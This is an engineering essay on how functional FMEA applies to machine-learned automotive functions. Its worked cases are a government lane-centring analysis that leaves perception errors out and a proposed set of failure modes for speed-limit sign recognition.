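# Functional failure mode and effects analysis of functions implemented by machine learning

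## What functional FMEA is and what a learned function changes

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to anticipate how a product could fail. A team goes through the product item by item, lists the ways each item could fail, traces the consequences of each failure, and decides which failures call for a design change. In a functional FMEA, the items are functions. A function is something that part of the product should do, written as a verb and an object, such as "report coolant temperature" or "detect pedestrians". The team judges each function by its output and doesn't yet need to know what hardware or code will produce it.

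Engineers developed the method for equipment that people had designed piece by piece. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples of inputs and correct outputs, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the function's outputs mostly match the correct ones. The resulting function may detect pedestrians very well, but nobody has specified the steps by which it does so. Functional FMEA seems to suit such a function because it starts from outputs, but the rest of the analysis may not work as well because it relies on knowing how those outputs are produced.

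Accounts of the method's origin disagree. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces it to a 1949 US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, while *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from the Reliability Analysis Center, a US defence information centre, credits NASA. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) uses the 1949 date and notes that authors differ on both the year and the organisation. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966), a set of guidelines for the Apollo programme, dealt with hardware items. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), usually called MIL-STD-1629A, included a functional approach alongside the hardware one but excluded software from its scope. The car industry later gave functions more weight. In 2019 the US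 Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook, and AIAG's summary of it, *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, lists an increased focus on function-based FMEA among the changes.

### The worksheet

An FMEA produces a table. In its simplest form, each row traces one failure mode from a cause to its effects. The row below is an invented example for an ordinary car function, shown vertically to make it easier to read. The ratings use ten-point scales where 10 is worst.

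| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Report coolant temperature to the engine controller, correct to within 3 °C |
| Failure mode | Reported temperature is 30 °C below the true temperature |
| Effects | Local: the controller receives a low but believable value. Next level up: the radiator fan starts too late. Vehicle: the engine overheats without a warning and loses power |
| Severity | 8 |
| Cause | Corrosion in the sensor's connector adds resistance, and higher resistance means a colder reading |
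| Prevention control | Sealed connector with corrosion-resistant contacts |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection control | Bench test with extra resistance in the circuit, to check that the controller flags an implausibly slow warm-up |
| Detection | 4 |

People new to the method tend to confuse the failure mode with its cause. *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), a handbook from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, defines a failure mode as the "manner (or observable state) of failure", which is what someone could see from outside. In the Reliability Analysis Center's example of a transistor, the open circuit is the mode, and the cracked piece of silicon inside is the mechanism behind it. In the coolant row, corrosion is one cause of a low reading, and a wrong calibration table would be another.

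The entry "30 °C below" also depends on the entry above it. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) cites a working rule that engineers should measure a failure mode in the same unit as the function. Engineers therefore have to state the function and its tolerance before they can say how it fails.

Severity rates how bad the worst consequence would be, and occurrence rates how likely the failure is. Detection rates how likely the planned checks are to catch the problem before it reaches a user, and a higher number means a lower chance. Teams long multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number, here 8 × 3 × 4 = 96. The weakness of multiplying is that a frequent nuisance rated 3 × 8 × 4 also scores 96. The 2019 handbook replaced the product with tables that assign an "action priority".

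Detection can also mean noticing a failure in service. In its military standard, the Department of Defense used the detection column to record how an operator would notice the failure. The car industry covers this in a supplement called FMEA for monitoring and system response, where teams rate how well the vehicle itself can notice a fault and react to it.

For hardware, occurrence can be more than a rating. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the criticality of a failure mode as

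C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the part's failure rate, α the share of its failures that take this form, β the probability that the failure then has the stated effect, and t the operating time. For one common type of transistor, α is 0.57 for excessive leakage, 0.34 for a low breakdown voltage and 0.09 for an open circuit. Suppose such a transistor fails 0.2 times per million hours, runs for 1,000 hours, and always ends the mission if it fails open. Then C is 1 × 0.09 × 0.0000002 × 1,000, or about 1.8 in 100,000. Each factor comes from records of how similar parts have failed. Software has no such records. According to the VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), reliable failure probabilities for software do not exist, and a quantitative estimate is in most cases out of reach.

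### Functions above, components below

The military standard describes two approaches that use the same worksheet. In the hardware approach, analysts list individual parts and usually work upwards from the smallest. In the functional approach, they list functions and usually work downwards from the whole system. The Department of Defense recommended the functional approach where engineers could not yet identify the hardware items, or where the system was complex enough to need analysis from the top down.

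*Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (Duphily, 2009) shows what each approach catches, using example functional and part-level tables for a subsystem that unfolds a satellite's solar arrays or antennas. The subsystem has main and spare electronics and a single motor. In the functional table, the function "electronic drive" has the failure mode of not meeting its output requirements. The effect is loss of the main electronics, the remedy is to switch to the spare, and the severity is 3 on a scale where 1 is loss of the mission. The part-level table has a row, rated severity 1, for a short in one transistor in the same drive. The short keeps the drive's output on and heats the motor winding, and the heat might ruin the spare winding beside it.

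The functional row was true but too coarse, because "does not meet output requirements" covers both a drive that goes dead and a drive that will not switch off, and only the second threatens the mission. This does little harm in spacecraft practice, because engineers make the functional table during early design and follow it with a part-level table once there are circuits to analyse.

The two levels connect through the cause column. According to Quality Digest, analysts following the 2019 handbook evaluate the failure mode at the element in focus and look for its causes at the next lower level. The Department of Defense similarly required a team working at the second level of a system to consider failure causes at the third. A corroded connector is a cause in the coolant row and would be a failure mode in the connector's own FMEA. Repeating this at each level produces a chain from a chemical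 process to a stranded driver, but each step requires a next level down with functions of its own.

Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, studied a simulation model of an electric bicycle and its conventional control software. They injected 13 realistic faults into signals such as the measured speed and the speed controller's output, then ran the simulation. In one run, the controller's output froze once the motor passed 50 revolutions per minute. The motor's speed rose to 300, well above the roughly 170 that corresponds to the European legal limit, then fell to 20 and began to oscillate. For 5 of the 13 faults, the simulated effect differed from what the engineers had expected, which is a good reason to simulate effects instead of guessing them. The experiment was possible because every signal had a name and a known purpose.

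### The usual failure modes

Teams usually start from a list of failure modes. The 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook has a list of seven, which Campean and colleagues reproduce. A function can be missing altogether, partial, degraded, intermittent or unintended, or it can exceed its acceptable limit or come too late. Earlier versions of the handbook lacked the last two modes. The handbook does not present the list as exhaustive, and part of the list's appeal is that it is short enough for a team to go through in full for every function.

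Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues give a more systematic scheme in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which sorts failures by how the delivered service is wrong. In a content failure the information is wrong, and in a timing failure it arrives too early or too late. When both the information and the timing are wrong, the service has either halted, in the extreme case producing no output at all, or become erratic, as when a device babbles.

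In everyday conversation, engineers use four terms for failures. Loss, or omission, means no output when one is needed. Commission means the function acts or reports something when it should not. Degradation means the function works but worse than specified, and wrong value means an output at the right time with incorrect content. The table compares all three vocabularies, whose terms match only approximately.

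| AIAG and VDA mode | Coolant example | Everyday term | Avižienis scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No function | No reading arrives | Loss | Halt |
| Partial function | Readings arrive only above 60 °C | Degradation | Partial failure |
| Degraded function | The error grows over the years | Degradation | Content, once outside tolerance |
| Intermittent function | Readings stop and restart | Repeated loss | Erratic |
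| Unintended function | Overheating warning for a cool engine | Commission | Content, or early timing |
| Exceeding function | Reading is 30 °C too high | Wrong value | Content |
| Delayed function | Reading arrives five seconds late | Loss until it arrives | Late timing |

The failure in the row worked out earlier, a reading 30 °C too low, does not clearly fit any mode in the first column. It does not exceed anything, and the sensor is still functioning. Most teams would probably call it partial or degraded function. The industry's list developed around machines that deliver an amount of something, such as torque or pressure, where too little, too much and nothing cover most of what goes wrong. A function that delivers information can be wrong in ways that are neither too little nor too much, and "content failure" covers those cases but gives very little detail about them. Campean and colleagues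 adapted the seven modes for outputs that are categories, such as the type of a traffic sign.

Avižienis and colleagues add two ideas that matter for learned functions. First, they define failure against the function itself, not the written specification, so a service can meet every written requirement and still fail because the requirements described the function badly. They concede that failures then become "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only from its consequences. Second, they separate signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. A believable wrong value is harder to notice than a sensor that goes silent.

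### Guidewords and HAZOP

Another way to find failure modes is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which began in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team divides a design into small sections, states what each section should do and which parameters describe it, and then applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "late", to each parameter. For the coolant function, "no" means a missing reading, "more" means a reading that is too high, and "late" means a reading that arrives after the engine has overheated. For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Many analysts use the same guidewords to fill in the failure mode column of an FMEA.

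The VDA considers HAZOP effective for software if the team understands the function, its parameters and the consequences of deviations. It also notes that HAZOP does not rate risk, is weak on interactions between components, and depends heavily on the moderator. The relevant parameters are harder to identify for perception functions. For a pedestrian detector, "more" could mean too many pedestrians, a box drawn too large or a distance estimated too long, so the guideword is useful only once the team has decided which parameters to consider. Some analysts have therefore rewritten the guidewords for cameras.

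### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Two international standards cover the safety of road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. Engineers identify what could go wrong, rate each hazard by severity, by exposure to the situation and by how well people could control it, and derive a safety goal with a required level of rigour. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even when a system works exactly as built.

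The weakness behind such a case is called a functional insufficiency, and it may lie in the specification or the performance. It does no harm until a triggering condition, some circumstance in the scene, turns it into a hazardous output. Engineers limit the exposure by defining an operational design domain, which sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system should work. The VDA lists several sources of trouble, including insufficient training data, inaccurate interpretation of sensor data and unknown boundary conditions.

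A woman in a dark coat crosses a road at dusk in front of a car with a camera. If the car does not detect her because a loose cable stops the image from reaching the computer, that is a malfunction. If a good image arrives and the detector still misses her, even though nothing has broken, that is a functional insufficiency, and the coat and the dusk are its triggering condition.

Functional FMEA classifies failures by a function's output, which is the same in both events. They therefore share one failure mode, "no pedestrian reported when one is present", with the same effects and severity. Their entries for cause and control differ, because a better connector would fix the first but not the second. Both are failures under the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, but a team that takes "failure" to mean "something broke" will record only the cable fault.

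### What training leaves out

A learned function gets its mapping from input to output by training on data. In a camera-based pedestrian detector, this function is usually a neural network. The network passes pixel values through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score. The numbers used in the multiplications are called weights. There are often many millions of them, and training sets their values.

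An FMEA that treats the network's layers as items has no specified behaviour to check them against. A failure mode is a departure from intended behaviour, and although engineers can record the twelfth layer's output precisely, nobody specified what that output should be. Nor are the weights divided by task. The same weight can contribute to the detection of pedestrians, cyclists and lamp posts, and retraining may change all the weights. Researchers sometimes find units that respond to recognisable things, such as wheels, but such a finding only describes the unit's current behaviour and does not make it a requirement. If the unit stops responding to wheels after retraining and the bounding boxes stay correct, the change is not a failure.

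This removes inputs that analysts normally have. The Reliability Analysis Center lists a functional breakdown of the system, block diagrams, a theory of operation and software specifications among the inputs to a functional FMEA. For conventional software, the VDA also expects a functional architecture with interfaces, data flows and operating states, and directs analysts to logical faults such as wrong transitions between states. A car maker can supply all of this for the system around a pedestrian detector, but the breakdown stops at the detector itself, which is a single box. The second pass that worked for the satellite motor can't be applied here because there are no parts to analyse.

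Occurrence also changes meaning. A network's weights do not wear out, so on sound hardware it will normally produce the same boxes for the same image however long it has been in use. How often it misses someone therefore depends on how often it receives the kind of image it misses. A miss rate of 2 per cent on daytime city streets depends on both the detector and those streets, and it may be a poor guide to the miss rate on a country road at night.

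Engineers can compare the detector's outputs with the ground truth, the correct answer, which usually comes from people who have labelled the images. A pedestrian the detector misses is a false negative, and a reported pedestrian who is not there is a false positive. If ten people are in view and the detector draws nine boxes, eight of which match a person, it has made two false negatives and one false positive. These errors seem at first to be the same as loss and commission, and much of the case for applying functional FMEA to perception rests on that match.

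The match is less exact than it looks, partly because a detector's missed pedestrians and phantom detections are linked. Engineers choose a confidence score below which the system ignores a box, and if they lower it to catch more pedestrians, they will usually get more phantom ones as well. The remedy for one failure mode can therefore worsen the other, whereas a dead circuit and a spurious warning in the coolant sensor can have separate causes and remedies.

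The other difficulty is that the failure mode depends on the rule for how much a box must overlap a person to count as a match. A box drawn a metre to the side may pass as a correct detection with a wrong position, which is a single wrong value. Under a stricter rule, the same box counts as a false positive (a commission) and the person beside it as a false negative (a loss).

### Four conditions of fit

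Functional FMEA may still work for learned functions, but it could fail on any of these four points. We can judge published analyses from driving and spaceflight on the same points.

1. A correct output is defined. Without a ground truth and a tolerance, nobody can say whether an output departs from what was wanted.
2. The modes cover the hazardous deviations. A dangerous output that fits no entry on the list may never get a row, and then nobody rates it or guards against it.
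3. The modes are distinct. If two analysts can file the same event under different modes, they will count some failures twice, overlook others and produce ratings that no one can compare.
4. Each mode leads to causes and controls. From a row that stops at the effect, engineers learn that a failure would be bad but not what to change.

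## Lane centring: a US government analysis that left perception errors out

An automated lane centring system steers a car continuously to keep it on a chosen path within its lane. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), Becker, Yount and colleagues at the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, analysed a generic system of this kind for the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Functional FMEA was one of their three methods. The worksheets fill a separate volume of appendices, so anyone can check which rows would still hold if the lane detector were a trained network.

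The system runs in a loop, starting with sensors that detect the lane markings. Cars on sale at the time used cameras, and some prototypes added lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A control module then calculates a reference path, which may be the middle of the lane or, on a bend, a line closer to the inside. It compares the car's position and heading with that path and sends the steering a torque command to correct any difference. Some designs limit the torque, for instance to 3 newton metres, so that the driver can overpower it.

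Becker and colleagues followed the concept phase of ISO 26262, the stage before anyone has settled on a design, and did not assume a particular method for finding the lane markings. The method could be hand-written rules about bright edges or a neural network trained on labelled road images.

### Seven guidewords, five hazards

The team started with a HAZOP. They listed 24 functions, including four that together amount to "estimate lane geometry": detecting the left markings, detecting the right markings, determining the lane's width and determining the car's position in it. They applied seven guidewords to each function. Four describe a function that is lost, intermittent, active when nobody requested it, or locked, with its output stuck at one value. The other three describe an output that is too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

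Unlike the car industry's seven failure modes, this list includes wrong direction and stuck output, which both matter for steering, but it has no entry for lateness. At 100 km/h, a lane position that arrives half a second late describes a place 14 metres back. The team considered late steering commands in their third method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts ask under what circumstances each command in a control loop would be unsafe.

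Becker and colleagues identified 153 malfunctions in the HAZOP, of which 113 could lead to a vehicle-level hazard. They warn that the total depends on how the analysts define the functions and interpret the guidewords, so it reflects how thorough the analysis was more than how dangerous the system is. They merged the HAZOP and STPA results into five hazards.

They then rated each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, as ISO 26262 requires, and assigned it the resulting automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). ASILs run from A to D, with D the strictest.

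| Hazard | Driver engaged (automation Levels 1 and 2) | Driver not engaged (Level 2), or Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering correction, so the car leaves the lane | B | D |
| Too much steering correction, so the car leaves the lane | D | D |
| Lane centring stops without warning | B | D |
| Driver and system hand over control badly | B | D, where a person can take over |
| Lane centring gets in the way of other vehicle systems | B | D |

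At Level 2 the car handles steering and speed while the driver watches the road, and from Level 3 the driver doesn't have to watch. The team split Level 2 in two because of reports that drivers were misusing such systems. One study they cite found that a distracted driver takes about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert. Others suggest that it takes about 10 seconds for the driver's attention to return to the road.

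The first two hazards differ only in controllability. The team gave both the top ratings for severity and exposure on a divided road at 100 to 130 km/h. They judged that an attentive driver could easily correct a car that drifts because the system steers too little, so the first hazard is rated B. A car that steers itself out of the lane is hard to control even for an attentive driver, so the second is rated D. If a detector classifies something else as a lane line, the control module will steer towards the wrong path, which can cause the second hazard.

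### Four steps out of seven

Becker and colleagues then carried out the functional FMEA, using a seven-step procedure that fills in the worksheet from the function to the detection rating. They stopped after the fourth step, which identifies causes, and left out occurrence, controls and detection because, without a specific design, they had no controls to list and no data for the ratings. They describe the worksheet as a living document for a manufacturer to continue.

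That is reasonable for a concept study, but the analysis therefore does not test the steps that are hardest for a learned function. A manufacturer could use service records to fill in the likelihood of a broken connector in a conventional sensor, but for a trained lane detector it would need to know how often its customers drive on roads with misleading markings.

The worksheet covers four parts of the lane centring system and nine systems connected to it. It contains 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults. The control module accounts for 16 modes and 37 faults, and the lane detection sensors account for 6 modes and 22 faults. NHTSA's appendices have a separate table for each hazard, so the effect appears as the table's title and each row lists only a subsystem, a failure mode and its causes.

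Three rows concern lane geometry. In the first, the lane detection sensors incorrectly detect lane or roadway markings. This failure has 20 causes, including short circuits, loose power connectors, electromagnetic interference, corrosion, vibration, extreme temperature, ageing and poor maintenance. In the second, the sensors incorrectly determine the width of the lane because of any hardware or software fault already listed. In the third, the control module incorrectly determines the car's position in the lane. Its causes are the earlier faults, plus a fault in the algorithm that calculates the position.

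The word "incorrectly" is too broad in these rows. All three appear, with the same causes, in both the table for too little steering and the table for too much. The rows for the yaw rate sensor, which measures how fast the car is turning, are more precise. A reading above the true value appears under too little steering, while a reading below it or in the opposite direction appears under too much. A turn rate is a single number that can only be too high, too low or reversed, so the analysts could give each error its own row. The HAZOP had similarly separated lane-marking errors into seven deviations that lead to different hazards, but the FMEA combined them into one.

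A coarse row hides the important distinction, as it does for the satellite drive in Duphily's guide. Engineers can't recover that distinction from a part-level table, because a trained lane detector doesn't have one.

The analysis also lists 20 causes for wrongly detected markings, but only two concern software: corrupted parameters and a fault in the calculation of the sensor's output. The team's limited field evidence points more towards software. They found 12 complaints from car owners about lane keeping or lane centring systems, and where a complaint suggested a cause, it was usually an error in the control software. These complaints are weak evidence, because there are few of them and the owners could not see inside the system, but they give little reason to think that wiring was the main problem.

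### Errors without a fault

Becker and colleagues analysed malfunctions in the electronics. They explicitly excluded failures of the sensors, or of the algorithms that combine sensor data, when no electronic malfunction is the cause, and they give perception failures and poor lighting as examples. They say the safety of the intended functionality would need a separate analysis.

The exclusion of perception failures seems to directly cover a network that reports a tar seam as a lane line. The network is doing the calculation that training produced, on sound hardware, and there is no line of code to correct. By contrast, a programmer who swaps left and right in the code has certainly made a design mistake, and the team's example tests include swapping the two signals. One could still argue that a learned error belongs in the worksheet as a fault in the sensor's output calculation, because ISO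 26262 covers design mistakes in software as well as broken parts, and a badly trained network is arguably a design mistake.

The table below shows how the exclusion affects the analysis of one function, detecting the left lane markings. The deviations come from the HAZOP for that function, and the causes are illustrative.

| Guideword | Deviation | Cause inside the scope | Cause outside the scope |
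|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Detects no marking | Camera loses power | Worn paint on pale concrete |
| More than intended | Detects more markings than there are | Corrupted software parameters | Tar seam beside the real line |
| Less than intended | Detects fewer markings than there are | One of several sensors goes offline | Few double lines in the training images |
| Intermittent | Loses the marking and finds it again | Loose connector | Tree shadows across the line |
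| Incorrect direction | Swaps left and right | Crossed camera channels | None likely |
| Not requested | Detects a marking where there is none | Electrical interference | Skid mark on an unmarked road |
| Locked function | Does not update as the car moves | Software crash | None likely |

The analysis still describes every deviation, and the HAZOP even lists ghost markings, the traces of old paint, as an example of "more than intended". The exclusion removes the causes in the right-hand column, which are probably the more common ones for a camera with a trained detector. An engineer working from the FMEA would protect the power supply and the connectors, which would not stop the car from following the tar seam.

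The guidewords also fit one dangerous case poorly. Suppose the left line has faded and the detector picks up a tar seam instead. There is one marking on the left and the detector reports one, so there are neither too many nor too few. An analyst could record this as a missed line and a phantom one, or as a single line in the wrong place. A badly placed box around a pedestrian is ambiguous in the same way.

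The HAZOP does cover this error under functions further along. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a centred car 1.8 metres wide has 90 centimetres on each side. If the seam starts at the left line and veers outwards by 1 metre for every 50 metres of road, after 100 metres it is 2 metres outside the real boundary, and the apparent middle of the lane has moved 1 metre to the left. At 100 km/h, a car that follows the apparent middle exactly is 10 centimetres over the real line 3.6 seconds after the seam begins. Two HAZOP entries fit this case: the system judges the lane to be wider than it is, and the car to be further from the boundary than it is. The first suggests a control, because software can reject a lane that suddenly measures 5.6 metres even if nobody knows why the network detected the seam instead of the line.

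Old markings can defeat that check. Roadworks often shift a lane sideways and leave both of the old lines visible. If the detector follows the old pair, it reports the right number of lines at the right distance apart, but in the wrong place. The car can detect this error only with independent information about the lane's position, such as a detailed map or a sensor that does not respond to paint.

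STPA did not fill the gap, although it produced 1,005 causes, far more than the FMEA. The largest group, with 312 entries, is external disturbances. The prompts for it in NHTSA's appendices are all things that disturb the equipment: electromagnetic interference, cosmic rays, vibration, manufacturing defects, heat, moisture, organic growth, physical chafing and magnetic interference. The list omits low sun and worn paint, which change the image without disturbing the equipment.

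### Requirements for a detector nobody analysed

Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements from the FMEA and STPA. They added 26 more that fall outside the functional safety concept of ISO 26262, drawing partly on a US military standard for system safety. Of these 73 requirements, 34 apply to the control module and only 4 to the lane detection sensors. Two of those four require the sensors and connected sources such as maps to support whatever level of redundancy the designers choose. The third concerns cross-checks between different types of sensor, and the fourth sets a minimum reporting frequency but leaves its value to be determined.

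None specifies how accurately the sensors must locate a lane line. Because the study isn't about a particular car, it can leave figures blank, as it does for several time limits, but it has no placeholder for this one. Without a tolerance, an analyst cannot say whether a line reported 20 centimetres from its true position is a failure.

Although the analysis excludes perception errors, one additional requirement is that the control module detect perception failures that may affect safe operation, such as those caused by weather, lighting, ghost markings, skid marks and debris. The requirement is sensible, but the FMEA tables for the two steering hazards contain no cause involving light, weather or the road surface, so they don't help an engineer decide which perception failures to look for. It is also much harder to meet than the others. The team describe checks for a sensor whose output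 is out of range, stuck, offset or oscillating, but a smooth, believable lane line falsely detected along a tar seam would pass most of these.

The exclusion also affects the team's advice on redundancy. The team compares a design that uses several sensors of the same type, such as three cameras, with one that mixes types, such as cameras and lidar. In their example allocation, the same-type design is generally suitable at every level of automation. The mixed design would need detailed further analysis at Levels 4 and 5, where the driver may be unable to help, partly because comparing different kinds of data is complicated. This makes sense for electronic faults, since two working cameras can outvote a broken one. However, three cameras running the same trained detector are likely to make the same mistake about the same seam, and voting would not catch it. The mixed design is therefore more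 promising for learned errors.

The example tests also leave out perception errors. In the seven scenarios, engineers would cut power, short-circuit sensors, expose them to temperatures below −29 °C or above 54 °C, or send false signals, but they would not test the system on a road with misleading markings.

NHTSA analysed the excluded perception errors separately, in a 2020 study of a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", a system that drives on motorways without constant supervision. The study covered the safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448, for the system's lane centring and lane changing. This approach treats a faded line or a low sun as a triggering condition, which analysts can trace to a hazard without first finding a fault. A manufacturer that carries out only the first analysis will have a worksheet that looks complete but omits these errors.

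### When the rating removes the component

The risk rating can also exclude errors by learned components before anyone draws up an FMEA. If the combination of severity, exposure and controllability is mild enough, ISO 26262 assigns no integrity level. The component is then labelled QM (quality management) and needs no special functional safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026), argues that engineers wrongly treat this label as proof that a component cannot cause harm.

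Their example is hands-off driving, a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The feature becomes available only if a perception component finds that the lane markings are clear and the road has the right shape. If the component wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go where the car still needs manual steering. In the functional safety analysis, they rated unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. In a second analysis under ISO 21448, they found a hazard with the same severity and controllability, both in the second of three classes above zero, and traced it to a possible flaw in what the component had learned.

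The standard's rating table explains how both results can be true. With that severity and controllability, a hazard is QM only if exposure is in one of the two lowest classes, so the label depends on the situation being rare. ISO 21448 makes no exception for rare situations and calls for further evaluation whenever a hazard could injure someone and people could not generally control it. Before launch, a team may know little about how often a learned function will encounter roads that mislead it.

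The example is less convincing than the principle, because Abbaspour and colleagues did not measure how often the component approves the wrong road and assumed for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk was above the acceptable limit. The QM rating is also open to dispute. Becker and colleagues refused to assume that a Level 2 driver is always ready, and rated every hazard D when the driver is not engaged. They also required that lane centring not engage on roads for which it was not designed, and tied this requirement to integrity levels B and D. By their reasoning, a feature that invites drivers to let go of the wheel would probably not be rated QM.

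A better rating would bring the component back into the functional safety analysis, but the worksheet would still list only its electronic faults. To address the learned error itself, Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the car use diverse sensing methods to confirm that it is within its operational design domain.

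## Traffic sign recognition: fitting failure modes to the type of output

In the lane centring worksheet, the word "incorrectly" covered errors that lead to opposite hazards. A better set of failure modes might have separated these errors. Campean and colleagues tried to write such a set for systems that contain machine learning. They started from the seven failure modes in the AIAG and VDA handbook, asked what each means for different types of output, and added an eighth. Their example is a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match.

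Some manufacturers have already tried to sell this feature, and drivers commonly complain that the car brakes hard because it has detected a speed limit that is too low, or that it misses a sign and keeps driving above the legal limit.

The system has a camera and a trained module. The module typically uses a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to find signs, classify them and track them from one image to the next. It sends the cruise control two outputs, the upcoming speed limit and the distance to where that limit starts. The cruise control then uses the engine, gears and brakes to reach the new speed comfortably.

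### Categories and measurements

The speed limit is a categorical output because the module picks it from the fixed set of values used on a country's signs. The distance is a continuous output because it can be any number of metres. Campean and colleagues argue that the type of output determines which failure modes make sense.

For the sign's category, the analysis drops the failure modes "degraded function" and "exceeding function". A motor's torque can decline over time or exceed its limit, but a module that reports 70 for a sign showing 50 is simply wrong. The analysis therefore classes every wrong category as "partial function", although the name poorly fits an answer that is complete but false. "Exceeding function" still applies to distance, since the module may read a sign correctly but report it as 120 metres away when it is 80 metres away.

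They add a mode called "early function". Under the original list, analysts would have to classify an early category as unintended function, and an early continuous output as either unintended or intermittent function, depending on what the system was doing before. Campean and colleagues expected a separate mode to help engineers remember that outputs can come too soon, and to make different teams more likely to classify the same event in the same way. The separate mode is useful for sign recognition because a car leaving a village may correctly read the 80 sign ahead and accelerate while still in the 30 zone. But the function is meant to read signs in advance, so an early output is a failure only if the specification defines when the car may act on a sign.

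They then compared their modes for categories with the content and timing failures of Avižienis and colleagues.

| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

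Three of the eight failure cells contain two modes. A correct value that arrives late counts as intermittent function if the system can compensate for the delay, and as no function if the delay is significant. Campean and colleagues recognize that an engineer must already know the effect to choose between them, whereas FMEA practice is to settle the failure mode first so that the effect doesn't bias it. They propose that the timing requirement state a target and also grade the possible delays. That would settle the late cell, provided somebody writes the grades. Nothing similar settles the two early cells, where the old label remains available next to the new one, so two teams could still disagree about which mode applies.

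The table also has no place for "delayed function", although the handbook includes it and Campean and colleagues use it in their example. It has no obvious cell for a phantom sign either. Lorries in some countries carry a sticker showing their maximum speed, and a camera may read one as a road sign. That reading is neither early nor late, because there is no right time to report a limit that does not exist. Most analysts would probably call it unintended function.

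### Cruise control that reads signs

Campean and colleagues treated the sign reader as a black box and analysed its two outputs separately. The table below applies their failure modes to both outputs, with illustrative examples.

| Mode | Speed limit | Distance to where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| No function | No limit reported at a 30 sign | No distance reported |
| Partial function | 30 read as 80 | 80 metres reported as 50 |
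| Degraded function | Not used | Estimates get worse over the years |
| Exceeding function | Not used | 80 metres reported as 120 |
| Intermittent function | The reading comes and goes | The distance comes and goes |
| Unintended function | Limit read from a lorry's sticker | Distance to that sticker |
| Early function | New limit applied before the sign | Distance sent before it is wanted |
| Delayed function | Limit reported after the car has passed the sign | Distance arrives too late to brake gently |

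As with the low coolant reading, no failure mode specifically covers a distance that is too short, and partial function is only the closest match.

Analysing the outputs separately assumes that they fail independently. Campean and colleagues point out that the distance can be right when the limit is wrong. However, a trained module works out both from the same pixels, so a blurred or half-hidden sign is likely to spoil both, and a missed sign always loses both. Campean and colleagues say that analysts should account for the correlation where the failures are dependent, but a team can only do that with measured errors.

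The analysis stops after listing the failure modes. The next step would be to identify their effects, and Campean and colleagues expect that most of the modes could have safety or legal consequences. The causes would be failures one level down, in the camera and the trained module. Identifying a smeared lens as a cause is useful because someone can clean it, but the module has no lower level to explain why it reads 30 as 80. Campean and colleagues would treat a branch in front of the sign as a "noise factor", an outside influence that the design should withstand.

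They conclude that their categories "have worked well". Their evidence is one example at the concept stage, which they chose and classified themselves, with no trained model and no measured errors. It shows that they could find a label for each failure they thought of. They also claim that the new list makes classification more consistent. Testing that claim would require two teams to label the same logged errors independently and then compare results.

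The drivers' complaints suggest where the labels would fit poorly. Braking for a limit that is too low is partial function, and missing a sign is no function. Reading 30 as 80 is also partial function, so it shares a row with the unnecessary braking, although it has the same effect as a missed sign.

### 132 ways to misread a speed limit

Suppose a country has 12 speed limits, from 10 to 120 km/h in steps of 10. The module can misread each limit as any of the other 11, which gives 12 × 11 = 132 confusions if reading 30 as 80 and reading 80 as 30 count separately. A missed sign and a phantom sign for each limit bring the total to 156 possible errors. The scheme above treats all 132 confusions as a single failure mode.

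Reading 30 as 80 and reading 80 as 30 need separate rows in the analysis because their effects, severities and controls differ. If the car reads 30 as 80, it may accelerate through a village. At 80 km/h it has about seven times the kinetic energy it had at 30 and needs about seven times the distance to brake. Engineers could prevent this acceleration by having the car wait for a map or a second sign to confirm any higher limit. If the car reads 80 as 30, it slows sharply on a fast road, and the danger comes from the traffic behind. Engineers could reduce that danger by capping how hard the car may brake for a sign.

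*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes a similar distinction for objects on the road. A Type I error makes an object seem more dangerous than it is, and a Type II error makes it seem less dangerous. Either error matters for safety only if it changes the safety decision of the planner, the software that chooses what the car does. By analogy, reading a speed limit of 80 as 30 is a Type I error, and reading 30 as 80 is a Type II error. Type I errors can also cause harm, since needless braking can lead to a rear-end collision.

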